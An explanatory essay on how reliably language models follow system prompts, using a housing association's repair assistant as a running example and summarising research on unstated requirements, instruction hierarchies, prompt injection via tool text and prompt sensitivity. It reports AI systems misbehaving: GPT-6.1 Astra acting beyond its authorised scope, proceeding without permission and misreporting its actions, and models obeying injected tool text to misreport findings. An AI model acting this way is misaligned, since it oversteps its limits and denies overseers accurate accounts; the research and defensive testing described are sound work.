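The two requirements-aware optimisers gained 4.8 percentage points on average. The Bayesian search also shortened the prompts by 41 to 45 per cent, largely by dropping requirements that the model met anyway. But neither optimiser gained even one point on travel advice, where individual prompts differed by more than that. COPRO-R's advantage over ordinary COPRO also depended on the budget. When COPRO could spend as much money as COPRO-R on the code task, it came within 0.2 per cent of COPRO-R, although it took 2.8 times as long.

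Both methods need a list of requirements and a reliable check for each, and producing these takes most of the effort of finding out what the prompt omits.

### Evidence from newer models

The models in the main experiments date from 2024 and early 2025. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern on two other tasks, health advice and lesson planning, and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025. No one seems to have directly repeated the experiments on 2026 models, but several studies of newer models address parts of the question.

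In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave models problems such as choosing a flat for a group whose preferences were partly unknown. The model had to choose a flat, ask a question or propose relaxing a constraint, and a program checked the complete answer. The researchers then repeated the problems with a prompt that spelled out what an answer had to contain.

| Model | Fully correct, original prompt | Fully correct, contents spelled out |
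|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.8% | 94.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.2% | 87.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.8% | 95.8% |

Much of this gap is about format. In the main run, GPT-6 Astra correctly recognised all 720 problems in which a constraint had to change, but failed every one because it did not put the resulting choice in the field the program checked. The original prompt had not consistently specified that field. This is more consistent with the results of Yang and colleagues than it first appears, because a model cannot learn the private conventions of one checking program from its training data, as it can learn that readers like a summary at the top. The longer prompt also improved the decisions themselves, though by much less, from 85.7 to 90.6 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5.

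Readers have requirements that are harder to spell out. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents*, had eight current models do research and business projects for a scripted client. The system prompt did not mention who would read the replies. A model judge found 54 per cent of the replies unusable, with rates of 30 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 82 per cent for Claude Opus 5. The judge agreed with the majority of five human annotators on 82 per cent of a sample. Most of the unusable replies mentioned files the client had never seen or used labels the model had made up during the work. Stating the requirements reduced the rate of unusable replies only from 52 to 43 per cent. Having a second model rewrite the reply reduced it to 36 per cent.

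Models' success rates depend heavily on how obscure the missing requirements are. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 scenarios with constraints that an agent could discover only by exploring its surroundings, and the best model passed 48.3 per cent. In *AcCoRD* (2026), a benchmark of shopping and travel planning, models including Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.1 satisfied between 70 and 95 per cent of the preferences users had left vague. Neither figure is an estimate of how the association's assistant would do.

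A model could avoid guessing by asking the user, but Wen and colleagues found that this was uncommon. They removed details from research questions and gave them to three agents, one of them based on GPT-5.4. Most often, the agents answered without any sign of recognising the gap. When they did acknowledge one, they usually stated an assumption and carried on. The answers met fewer of the original needs, but their citations were about as accurate as before, so a tester who checked only the citations would have missed the problem.

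### Tests for what the prompt omits

The association's builder therefore needs a list of requirements separate from the system prompt, with a test for each. If the assistant already replies to Polish tenants in Polish, the builder can leave out the instruction to do so and keep the prompt short, but should keep the test, because a new model version or an unrelated edit to the prompt could change that default.

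Repeating a request is a poor way to discover what the prompt leaves out, because a model often interprets an incomplete prompt the same way each time, and not necessarily as its writer intended. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) had models write ten programs for each incomplete task description. For 50 to 73 per cent of the tasks, depending on the model and benchmark, all ten programs behaved the same way.

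Reading replies to different requests works better, but it can take a long time. Yang and colleagues calculate how many outputs a person has to read to have a given chance of discovering an unstated requirement:

N = log(1 − P) / log(1 − r × v × n)

P is the desired chance of discovery, r is the share of requests to which the requirement applies, v is how often the model violates it in those cases, and n is how often the reader notices a violation. If a requirement applies to 20 per cent of requests, the model violates it half the time and the reader always notices, reading 29 outputs gives a 95 per cent chance of discovery.

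Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 5 per cent of the association's requests involve water near electrical fittings, the assistant omits the warning in 30 per cent of these, and the builder notices 80 per cent of the omissions. The builder would have to read 249 replies to have a 95 per cent chance of noticing at least one omission. A surveyor could tell the builder in a minute that the warning is required, and the builder could then write 30 requests about leaks near lights and sockets and count how many replies include it.

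## How reliably does a model follow the instructions it is given?

After finding that some replies omit the warning about water near lights, the builder would naturally add a line about it to the system prompt. The warning might then appear in 29 of the 30 test replies, up from 21 (both numbers are invented). The line has a strong effect because developers train models to follow instructions, by rewarding outputs that comply and adjusting the parameters to make similar outputs more probable.

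A rule in the prompt only changes the probabilities of the next tokens. No part of the model checks replies against the rule and blocks violations. The softmax formula never gives a token zero probability, so training can make violations rare but not impossible. Decoders that discard improbable tokens prevent some violations, but only by accident, since they discard tokens without regard to the rule.

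### Ten instructions at 97 per cent

Suppose that the system prompt contains ten instructions and the model follows each of them in 97 per cent of its outputs. If the failures are independent, so that breaking one instruction makes breaking another neither more nor less likely, the share of outputs that follow all ten is:

0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.74

If a model follows each of ten instructions 97 per cent of the time, and failures are independent, about one reply in four will break at least one. A 97 per cent rate for each instruction may also be hard to maintain, because models tend to follow each one less often as the list grows.

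Failures are often correlated, so the number of outputs that follow every instruction depends on how the failures cluster. In every row of this table, the model follows each instruction 97 per cent of the time, so 100 outputs contain 30 broken instructions on average.

| Pattern of failures | Outputs that follow all ten |
|---|---|
| No output breaks more than one instruction | 70% |
| Failures are independent | 74% |
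| Failures are concentrated in difficult requests | 82% |
| An output breaks all ten or none | 97% |

The third row assumes that nine requests in ten are easy, and that the model follows each instruction 99 per cent of the time on these and 79 per cent on the rest. It then follows every instruction in 90 per cent of replies to easy requests but only 9 per cent of replies to difficult ones. If the difficult requests come from distressed tenants reporting several faults at once, a builder who looks only at the overall figure of 82 per cent will miss a serious problem. The builder should therefore record which instructions each reply broke, as well as a pass rate for each instruction.

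### Instructions and enforced checks

A conventional program can check the model's output before it reaches a tenant or the repairs database, and block any output that breaks a rule. The association could back up three of its instructions this way.

| Instruction in the system prompt | What a program can enforce | What the program cannot decide |
|---|---|---|
| Mark each request as emergency, urgent or routine | Reject any other label | Whether the label is right |
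| Do not open duplicate jobs | Hold a second plumbing job at the same address for staff to approve | Whether the two jobs concern the same leak |
| Refer questions about rent to staff | Hold any reply that contains a sum of money | Whether a reply without figures gives advice about rent |

The builder also has to decide what happens to a blocked reply. Asking the model to try again works well if failures are independent, since a 3 per cent failure rate becomes 0.09 per cent after one retry. If something in the tenant's message caused the failure, the second attempt will probably fail too, and a member of staff should take over.

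A language model can check rules that are too vague for a conventional program, but its verdicts are also only probably right. In *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, Kariyappa and Suh (2026) had models review their own drafts for violations and rewrite them where necessary. The strongest version of this monitor reduced failures to follow rules by 81 to 99 per cent, depending on the model. When deliberate attempts to make the model disregard its instructions were adapted to the monitor, the reduction for OpenAI's GPT-5.3 was only 45 per cent.

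### Which instruction wins a conflict?

A model may also receive conflicting instructions. *Hierarchical Alignment* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the system prompt requires output in JSON, a data format that other software can read, while the user asks for plain text. Nobody is attacking the application, but the model can follow only one of the two instructions.

Developers train models to apply an instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions by source, when instructions conflict. System text comes first, then the user's messages, then text that arrives through tools, such as web pages and database records. Wallace and colleagues proposed this training in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). OpenAI follows the same principle, ranking its own instructions first, then the application builder's, then the user's.

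Tool text is the hardest to classify. Kariyappa and Suh point out that the same email is only information if the user wants a summary, but contains a request to act on if the user wants a reply. In the association's database, a plumber may have written "no access, close job" for the office staff. The assistant should treat the note as information about the visit. If it follows the note as an instruction, it may close a job the tenant has just asked about.

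McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) tested the ranking in *IH-BENCHMARK* with 2,323 conflicts between instructions. In some, the user asks for something that breaks a rule in the system prompt, such as "a couple of examples" when the system prompt forbids the word "example". In the others, the user sets an ordinary task, such as summarising emails, and a tool's output contains an instruction that the user did not give. The tested model passes if it keeps to the higher-ranking requirement. Programs scored most of the answers, and a language model helped with the rest. Its verdicts matched human ones on all 300 answers in a validation sample.

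Each of the 32 model configurations was run five times. Some of the results follow, and each figure gives equal weight to several kinds of requirement.

| Model | Kept the system's rule against the user | Kept to the user's task against tool text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (medium) | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 95.6% | 93.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| GLM 5 | 86.3% | 71.9% |
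| Kimi K2.5 | 79.8% | 65.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 33.7% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% |

On similar tasks without a conflict, the averages were 96.6 and 98.3 per cent, so the conflicts caused most of the failures. Models that did well on one kind of conflict usually did well on the other, but Grok 4.20 was an exception, so a builder cannot count on this. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted the tool text in all of roughly 9,000 attempts but broke about 7 per cent of the system's rules when a user asked it to.

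Results also varied with the type of requirement. When tool text contained an instruction to close other customers' support tickets, models refused 94.0 per cent of the time. When the instruction was to change the language of the reply, they kept to the original language only 45.9 per cent of the time, and when it was to misreport their findings, they reported them faithfully only 45.4 per cent of the time. A stray instruction in the association's records may therefore be more likely to distort a reply than to trigger an unauthorised action, and a tester who checked only actions would miss the distortion.

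Stronger wording in the system prompt increased compliance on average. When McCauley and colleagues told models to ignore attempts to override a rule, compliance in conflicts with users rose from 78.3 to 93.2 per cent. A detailed warning about tool text raised compliance in the other conflicts from 63.4 to 76.2 per cent. The benefit varied widely between models. Grok 4.20 improved from 31.0 to 88.9 per cent, but Amazon's Nova 2 Lite improved only from 31.6 to 35.2 per cent. The builder would therefore have to test such a warning on the model it uses.

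These percentages do not estimate how often an application will fail. The researchers generated the conflicts from templates and gave each category equal weight, whereas real conflicts may be rare and mostly of one kind. A model can pass without finishing the user's task, although the task was fully or substantially completed in 96 per cent of 10,000 sampled passes from the tool-text conflicts. The benchmark dates from July 2026, before the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

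### Where the failure occurs

To follow the hierarchy, a model has to identify the relevant instructions, determine which one ranks higher and write an answer that complies. Kariyappa and Suh examined reasoning traces, the working that some models write before their answers, to find which step failed. On safety rules, Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly failed at the last step. In one such failure, a model's trace included the correct conclusion that the answer must not contain a secret code, but the answer contained it.

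Kariyappa and Suh acknowledge that a trace is imperfect evidence of how a model reached its answer. Even so, the failure with the secret code illustrates why testers should score the answer and not accept a model's statement that it understands the rule.

The system prompt comes at the beginning of a conversation, so it gets further from the latest message with every exchange. When Kariyappa and Suh inserted up to eight harmless exchanges between a rule and the request that conflicted with it, failures generally became more common. On rules about form, such as word counts and capital letters, the traces of Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 increasingly omitted or misstated the relevant instruction.

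In a separate test, the system prompt told Gemma to answer only in English and the user's last message asked for French. Gemma kept to English in 61.7 per cent of cases when one exchange separated the two instructions, and in none when eight did. Even at that distance, it was right nearly every time when asked directly whether the instructions conflicted, so a separate check can help.

### Long conversations

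In real conversations, users also change their minds. Jia, Shen and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *One Battle After Another* with 150 conversations on everyday topics. At each turn, a program continued the current topic, started a new one or went back to an old one. It also added, removed or changed requirements, such as a word to include or a tone to use. A language model then turned the result into a user's message. A conversation ended when the model being tested had failed three turns in a row, on the assumption that a real user would give up then.

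GPT-5, the best of the ten models, met 88.6 per cent of individual requirements but met all of them in only 72.9 per cent of turns. The corresponding figures were 86.2 and 69.7 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro, and 64.4 and 48.2 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick. Each model's second figure is lower because missing one requirement fails the whole turn, as in the calculation with ten instructions, though here there were fewer instructions and the pass rates were lower.

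Failures also cluster. If GPT-5 had failed each turn independently at its average rate, it would have taken about 68 turns on average to fail three in a row, but its conversations lasted only 19.3. After a failed turn, it got the next one right only 29 per cent of the time. This is probably partly because some conversations were harder than others and because requirements accumulated. A requirement can also remain in force across turns, so a model that cannot meet it will keep failing.

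For all ten models, conversations ended at the highest rate around turns 4 and 11. Jia and colleagues interpret these points as limits on how much complexity the models can handle. The early peak may be partly due to the test's rules, which didn't allow a conversation to end before the third turn. Models did best when they had to include or avoid particular content, and worst when they had to keep track of words or characters throughout a reply.

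These models date from 2025, and newer ones may follow instructions for more turns. The clustering of failures matters more to the association than the exact number of turns. If the model's first reply to a tenant ignores an instruction, that tenant is more likely than others to get a second bad reply, so it would be sensible to pass the conversation to staff after one detected failure.

### Standing instructions for coding agents

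Programmers who use coding agents (models that write and edit files in a software project) usually keep their standing instructions in a file that the agent loads at the start of each session. They have many theories about how to write this file, such as that it should be short or that important rules should go at the top.

*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) tested several of these theories in 1,650 sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code. A configuration file told the agent to begin every function (a named block of code that does one job) it wrote or changed with the comment "@tracked". The rule was easy to understand, and a program could check it. Without the file, none of 1,669 functions had the comment. With a 250-line file and the rule near the top, Claude Sonnet 4.6 included the comment in 67.7 per cent of functions.

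McMillan then varied four features of the instructions.

| Feature | Variations | Functions with the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the file | 25 to 500 lines | 60.0% to 67.7% |
| Position of the rule | Top to bottom of a 250-line file | 61.8% to 67.7% |
| Number of files | One, two or four | 61.7% to 68.2% |
| Contradictory rule in a second file | Absent or present | 63.7% or 64.1% |

None of these differences was statistically detectable after correction for the number of comparisons. For length and contradiction, the data were roughly ten to twenty times more probable if the feature had no effect than if it had one, which is positive evidence of no effect. The evidence on position and number of files is weaker and rules out only differences of more than about six percentage points.

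The contradictory rule had no effect, although conflicts caused a lot of trouble in the hierarchy benchmark. This may be because the second file banned most comments inside functions only in general terms, while the first required one particular comment and gave a reason. A more specific contradiction might have had more effect.

Compliance depended far more on the agent's task than on the layout of the files. Sonnet 4.6 included the comment in 84.4 per cent of functions when it built a button, 71.3 per cent when it built an analytics page and 45.1 per cent when it reorganised an existing sidebar. Each additional function in a session also lowered the odds of compliance by 5.6 per cent on average, which would reduce a compliance rate of 70 per cent to about 57 per cent after ten more functions.

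The decline was uneven, and one of the three longer tasks showed no overall downward trend. McMillan noticed the pattern while analysing the data and wants others to replicate it before anyone treats it as established. Claude Opus 4.7 scored higher, at 82.0 per cent under the same instructions, but it ran on a newer version of Claude Code with different reasoning settings. It also produced a question instead of code in a quarter of its sessions.

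For anyone relying on such a file, the most important result is that a capable model did not follow a one-line rule in about a third of functions. McMillan notes that a missed rule may go unnoticed unless the project has tools to detect it. The study's scoring program could detect every missing comment, and programmers can run a similar check before accepting an agent's changes. The check will work equally well however many functions the agent has written.

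### GPT-6.1 Astra

Agents that can use the internet also have instructions about what they may access, and breaking these can do more harm than leaving out a comment. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a new test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. When tested without the safeguards OpenAI applies in its products, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did.

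Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra, also without its standard safeguards, in simulated cybersecurity tests. The model sometimes acted outside an explicitly stated scope, so a score of zero on one test did not mean that the problem was solved.

The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, did worse in OpenAI's own tests. On 28 September, the company confirmed that it had shelved the model, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* describes a model that carried on with tasks without asking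 for permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe. It also sometimes failed to report accurately what it had done, so a user could not rely on its account to discover a violation.

OpenAI did not publish failure rates with these statements, so outsiders cannot tell how far the model fell short. The reports suggest why better models do not automatically stay within their instructions. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become less likely to stop before a task was complete, and Jain said it was difficult to balance this persistence against staying within scope. An agent that tries to get around every obstacle may also try to get around a missing permission.

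OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports the company's claim that the documents the model produces follow users' directions more closely. A model could improve in this way without getting better at respecting limits on its actions. OpenAI no longer relies on instructions alone to keep its most capable models off other people's systems during training. It had paused this training after several security incidents, and resumed it only after cutting off the models' internet access.

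## How much does the result change when the same request is worded differently?

The association's builder could word the line about electricity in many ways. "Warn the tenant if water is near a light fitting" and "If a leak is close to a light, tell the tenant about the danger" mean the same thing to staff, but a model may respond to them differently. Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's results change when somebody rewords or reformats a prompt without changing its meaning.

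High sensitivity weakens any test that uses a single wording. The builder might reject a model that would have done well with a different first sentence, or choose one whose lead disappears once tenants write in their own words.

### Measuring the change

The simplest measure is the performance spread, which Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) defined in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. It is the difference between the best and worst average scores over a set of prompts with the same meaning:

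spread = maxᵢ m(pᵢ, D) − minᵢ m(pᵢ, D)

Here p₁ to pₙ are the prompts, D is the set of test items, and m(pᵢ, D) is the average score with prompt pᵢ. If three wordings of the association's system prompt scored 84, 80 and 73 per cent (invented numbers), the spread would be 11 points.

The spread between the best and worst wordings depends only on those two results, so it can never shrink as a tester tries more wordings. Chance also widens it. Even if every reply had an 80 per cent chance of passing, whatever the wording, twelve wordings tried on 100 requests each would show an average spread of about 13 percentage points.

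Replies can change with the wording even when the spread is zero. In this invented example, two wordings of the system prompt have the same accuracy on five requests.

| Request | Right label | Label with wording A | Label with wording B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smell of gas | Emergency | Emergency | Emergency |
| Dripping ceiling, baby in the house | Urgent | Urgent | Routine |
| Loose cupboard door | Routine | Routine | Routine |
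| No hot water | Urgent | Routine | Urgent |
| Water near a light fitting | Emergency | Urgent | Routine |

Both wordings get three of the five labels right, but they give three tenants different priorities. For the dripping ceiling and the hot water, one wording is right and the other is wrong. For the light fitting, both are wrong in different ways, so no measure of accuracy can detect the change.

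Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024) make this objection in *POSIX* and propose an index that compares the outputs themselves. For one item with N wordings, the formula is:

ψ = 1 / (N(N − 1)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ (1 / Lⱼ) × |log(P(yⱼ | xᵢ) / P(yⱼ | xⱼ))|

Here yⱼ is the model's reply to wording xⱼ, and Lⱼ is the number of tokens in that reply. P(yⱼ | xᵢ) is the probability that the model gives that same reply to wording xᵢ. If the wording makes no difference, the reply is equally likely under both wordings and ψ is zero. The index for a whole test is the average of ψ over its items.

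For the dripping ceiling, suppose that each label is one token. With wording A, the model gives "urgent" a probability of 0.8 and "routine" 0.1. With wording B, it gives them 0.3 and 0.6. It answers "urgent" to A and "routine" to B, so with natural logarithms:

ψ = ½ × (|ln(0.3 / 0.8)| + |ln(0.1 / 0.6)|) ≈ 1.39

If the model had answered "urgent" both times, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, the index ψ would have been 0.29. ψ therefore also rises when a rewording makes the model less confident without changing its answer. It tends to be higher when the replies are more varied or differ more in meaning.

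POSIX doesn't measure correctness, so a model that always gives the same wrong label can score close to zero. A tester also needs the probability that the model would give one prompt's reply to another prompt, which many hosted services don't supply. A builder without these probabilities can instead count the requests whose label changes, which is three out of five in the example.

### Differences from layout alone

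Researchers began to take prompt sensitivity seriously when they found that layout could cause it. Sclar and colleagues used 53 tasks in which the model had to choose from a set of permitted answers. They changed formatting features such as capitalisation, spacing, the numbering of options and the punctuation after a label like "Passage". The questions stayed the same across formats, as did the one or five worked examples in each prompt.

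With ten randomly chosen formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 percentage points. On a fifth of the tasks, the spread was at least 15 points for every version of Meta's LLaMA 2 tested. The largest spread was 76 points, for the version with 13 billion parameters. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56, although across 320 formats. Larger models, additional examples and training to follow instructions did not eliminate the spread.

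Later papers tend to repeat the figure of 76 points, but it is about ten times the median. The results on rankings may matter more to someone choosing a model. When one of the two larger LLaMA 2 models led the other by at least two points in one format, there was a 14 per cent chance that it would trail by at least two points in another. In 76 per cent of these reversals, both differences were statistically significant. A format that suited one model did not necessarily suit another, so testers could not make the comparison fair by finding one good format for all models.

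Later studies extended the finding from layout to wording. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a 2026 review and study, describes a test of 20 models on 39 tasks in which paraphrasing the prompts changed both the models' scores and their ranking. In another test, LLaMA 2 70B Chat scored 45 points higher with the best prompt than with the worst.

### How a scorer can create sensitivity

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argued in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the variation in these results came from rigid scoring rather than from the models. For example, a program that searches the reply for an exact string may record a mistake when the right option is "(2)" and the model writes "the second one".

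Some tests compute the probability of each permitted answer as the next piece of text and treat the most probable one as the model's choice, without having the model write a reply. If the model would normally have begun with a sentence of explanation, all the permitted answers may be improbable, and the most probable of them may not be the one it would have reached.

Either scorer can produce a spread in scores even when the model is equally good with every wording. Suppose a model answers 90 per cent of questions correctly with each of two prompts. With the first prompt, it answers with a single letter, which the program always recognises. With the second, it writes full sentences, and the program recognises only 60 per cent of the correct answers. The reported scores are then 90 and 54 per cent, a difference of 36 points.

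Hua and colleagues tested how often this happens by giving seven models the questions from six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates for each. They compared rigid scorers with a language model that judged whether each reply meant the same as the reference answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25 to 90 per cent under the rigid scorer. The standard deviation was 28 points under that scorer and 0.5 points under the model judge. The paper also reports a range of 17 points under the judge, but this must be a mistake, since 12 scores that far apart would have a standard deviation of at least 3.5.

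The choice of scorer also affected the rank correlation between templates, which measures how similar the order of the models was from one template to another. For the last column of this table, people checked one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark.

| Benchmark | Rank correlation, rigid scorer | Rank correlation, model judge | Questions with the same verdict under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
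| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA (science) | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science) | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |

The first four rows use four models each, and the last uses all seven. The rigid scorer for MATH did as well as the judge because it could simplify algebra and detect when two expressions were equal. A program can therefore be a good scorer if it accepts the different forms a correct answer may take.

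Sclar and colleagues mostly scored models by ranking the probabilities of the permitted answers, one of the methods Hua and colleagues criticise. Some of the 76-point difference may therefore come from the scoring method, but it is unclear how much, because the two groups tested different models and laid out their prompts differently.

### Where this explanation stops

The last column of the table shows that the scorer does not account for all of the variation between templates. Across all six benchmarks, including one of short factual questions, people gave the same verdict under every template for 73 per cent of questions. For the other 27 per cent, they judged the answer right under some templates and wrong under others. Hua and colleagues treat the 73 per cent as evidence of stability, which is reasonable for average scores but less reassuring for someone who asks a question only once.

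On MATH, the models ranked in almost the same order under every template, but the verdict changed on about a third of the sampled questions. The changes must have largely cancelled out, as they did in the example with five repair requests.

A rigid scorer's rejection of an answer can also be correct. If the repairs database accepts only "emergency", "urgent" and "routine", a reply of "fairly urgent" is a failure, even though a judge would understand it. If rewording the system prompt causes more such replies, the builder has found a fault in the application that a more lenient scorer would miss.

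Rewording a prompt can also change the verdicts of models used as judges. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) tested five models as judges, with five wordings of each judging instruction. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when all verdicts are identical and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. When the judges received the same prompt five times, kappa was 0.89. With five different wordings, it averaged 0.40 over the tasks and models that the paper lists, although the paper's headline figure is 0.24. People who followed the same reworded instructions reached 0.80.

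Judges' verdicts agreed more across wordings when they checked whether an answer followed from supplied evidence (average kappa 0.69) than when they rated general quality from 1 to 10 (0.28). Part of this difference arises because kappa counts a 7 and an 8 as a complete disagreement. On the three datasets with public human ratings, wording changed the correlation between judges and people by no more than 0.02, so individual verdicts changed far more than overall agreement with people.

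Rewording the instruction to the judge could also change which model ranked first. On one test of factual correctness, 43 per cent of the models' positions changed between wordings, while on one test of dialogue none did. These results are compatible with those of Hua and colleagues, who reworded the question to the model under test but not the instruction to the judge. If the association uses a judge to score politeness, the builder should keep the judge's prompt fixed while comparing models, and check whether another wording would change the result.

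### Agents that carry out tasks

Most of this evidence concerns questions with short answers. An agent that makes bookings or searches files takes many steps, so an early difference can affect every later step. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The tests used 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench.

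Each agent attempted every task five times with the original wording, because its result might change even if nobody altered the prompt. The researchers then had GPT-4o write five rewordings of each task and calculated prompt robustness:

R = min(accuracy with rewordings / accuracy with original wording, 1)

A prompt robustness of 1 means that accuracy did not fall on average. The formula ignores improvements and can hide a single bad wording. If, to use invented numbers again, an agent scored 80 per cent with the original wording and with four rewordings, but 40 per cent with a fifth, the average over the five rewordings would be 72 per cent. Prompt robustness would then be 0.9, despite the 40-point spread.

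Rabanser and colleagues found that models varied substantially in how well they handled reworded prompts. The newest were generally a little better, but many still did worse than with the original wording. The researchers were surprised that rewording caused more trouble than tool failures or changes in data format, which most models handled well.

Their best-known result is that reliability improved much less than accuracy over 24 months of releases, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. But the overall reliability score also covers whether an agent repeats its successes, handles faults and can predict when it is likely to fail. Prompt robustness makes up only a ninth of the score, so the slow progress does not by itself show that models remain as sensitive to wording as before.

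The study used one arrangement of tools and instructions for each benchmark, and a different arrangement might have changed the results. The airline test was also small, so a single task accounted for nearly four percentage points of the score in any one run. It is still the closest of these tests to the association's assistant, which also has to talk to customers and consult a database.

### Medical questions and tests of honesty

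Even a small effect could matter in medicine. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) reworded 100 questions from a medical benchmark by changing either individual terms or sentence structure. The five models tested were all old by 2026 standards and included GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.

Changing terms in the prompt reduced the share of valid responses by 2 to 3 percentage points, and changing its structure reduced it by 5 to 6. Among valid responses, the share that followed the prompt's instructions fell by 2 to 4 points when terms changed and by 4 to 7 when the structure changed. These modest declines offer limited support for the paper's claim that such unpredictability is unacceptable in healthcare, though a changed diagnosis could be serious for the patient.

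In one of the paper's examples, rewording a prompt caused two very different failures. The original prompt described a smoker with a chronic lung disease and asked for a diagnosis under the heading "answer". With different vocabulary, the model gave the right diagnosis but put it under the heading "My answer is". With a different sentence structure, it wrongly diagnosed fluid on the lungs. Software that expected the original heading might reject both replies, but only the wrong diagnosis could mislead a doctor.

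Some of the rewordings may also have changed the meaning. "Pyrexia" is a fair substitute for "fever", but the paper also replaces "auscultation", the act of listening to the body, with "stethoscope". A model that answers differently after that change may have interpreted the prompt correctly. Automatically generated paraphrases need to be checked, or the test will measure errors in the paraphrases.

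Wording could also affect tests of whether a model is honest or flatters its users. In a five-day project in 2026, a group on an AI safety course gave 14 models reworded versions of questions about honesty, persuasion and flattery. The group used only two or three base questions for each property, and ran the original wording 20 times and each variation four times. Most effects were inconsistent, and more capable models were not clearly more stable.

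In the flattery test, rewording the prompt changed most models' scores more than repeating it did. Presenting the question as hypothetical consistently increased flattery, especially in weaker models, though a hypothetical question is arguably a different question. The test used too few base questions to estimate how sensitive such evaluations are to wording, but the result justifies a larger test.

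### When another system prompt made little difference

Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) found no systematic effect even when they changed much more than a few words. Their benchmark, *PersistBench*, tests assistants that store facts about a user and add them to the system prompt of later conversations. A model fails if it brings an irrelevant memory into its answer ("leakage") or defers to the user's stored beliefs when the question calls for an objective answer.

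They ran 50 cases of each kind with general system prompts in the style of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The leakage rates were as follows.

| Model | ChatGPT-style prompt | Gemini-style prompt | Claude-style prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 12% | 16% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38% | 38% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 56% | 62% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 74% | 64% | 64% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 62% | 52% | 62% |
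| Average | 48% | 45% | 49% |

Individual models' results changed by up to 12 percentage points (six cases out of 50) between prompts, but no prompt was consistently better. Deference to stored beliefs varied even less. GPT-5.2 failed 58 per cent of the cases that tested this with every prompt, and three of the other models failed between 96 and 100 per cent.

These failure rates are so close to 100 per cent that a prompt could barely raise them. The benchmark also counts each of these cases as failed if any of three replies fails, which hides smaller changes. If a model failed 70 per cent of single replies independently, it would fail 97 per cent of cases, and an increase to 80 per cent would raise this only to 99 per cent. The leakage results are more informative because most of the rates are far from both 0 and 100 per cent.

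Rewording the users' questions had similarly small effects. Leakage fell from 36 to 34 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and rose from 68 to 76 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Instructions about memory had more effect. Telling models to ignore memories unless strictly necessary reduced harmful uses, but also suppressed useful ones. A builder who wants to change a particular behaviour should therefore address it directly in the prompt rather than rely on a different general style.

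### Which results are likely to change

The kind of task largely determines which changes to a prompt matter most. Chatterjee and colleagues measured POSIX, a prompt sensitivity index, for eight open-weight models with seven or eight billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, LLaMA 2 7B Chat's index was 0.81 when the template changed and 0.14 when the prompt was paraphrased. On open-ended tasks, it was 0.16 for the template change and 0.66 for the paraphrase. Template changes had the largest effect on multiple-choice questions for all eight models, and paraphrases had the largest effect on open-ended tasks for six.

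Current models can still be sensitive to wording in creative tasks. *AlienBench* (2026) asked models to invent a creature from another planet and scored the novelty of the result. Mistral Large 4 averaged 5.16 with the original prompt and 7.97 with one of five rewordings, the widest range reported for that model. On average, its scores also moved further from the original than any other model's. Each average came from only ten replies, and one of the other rewordings said the creature had "evolved", which may have given the model an extra idea.

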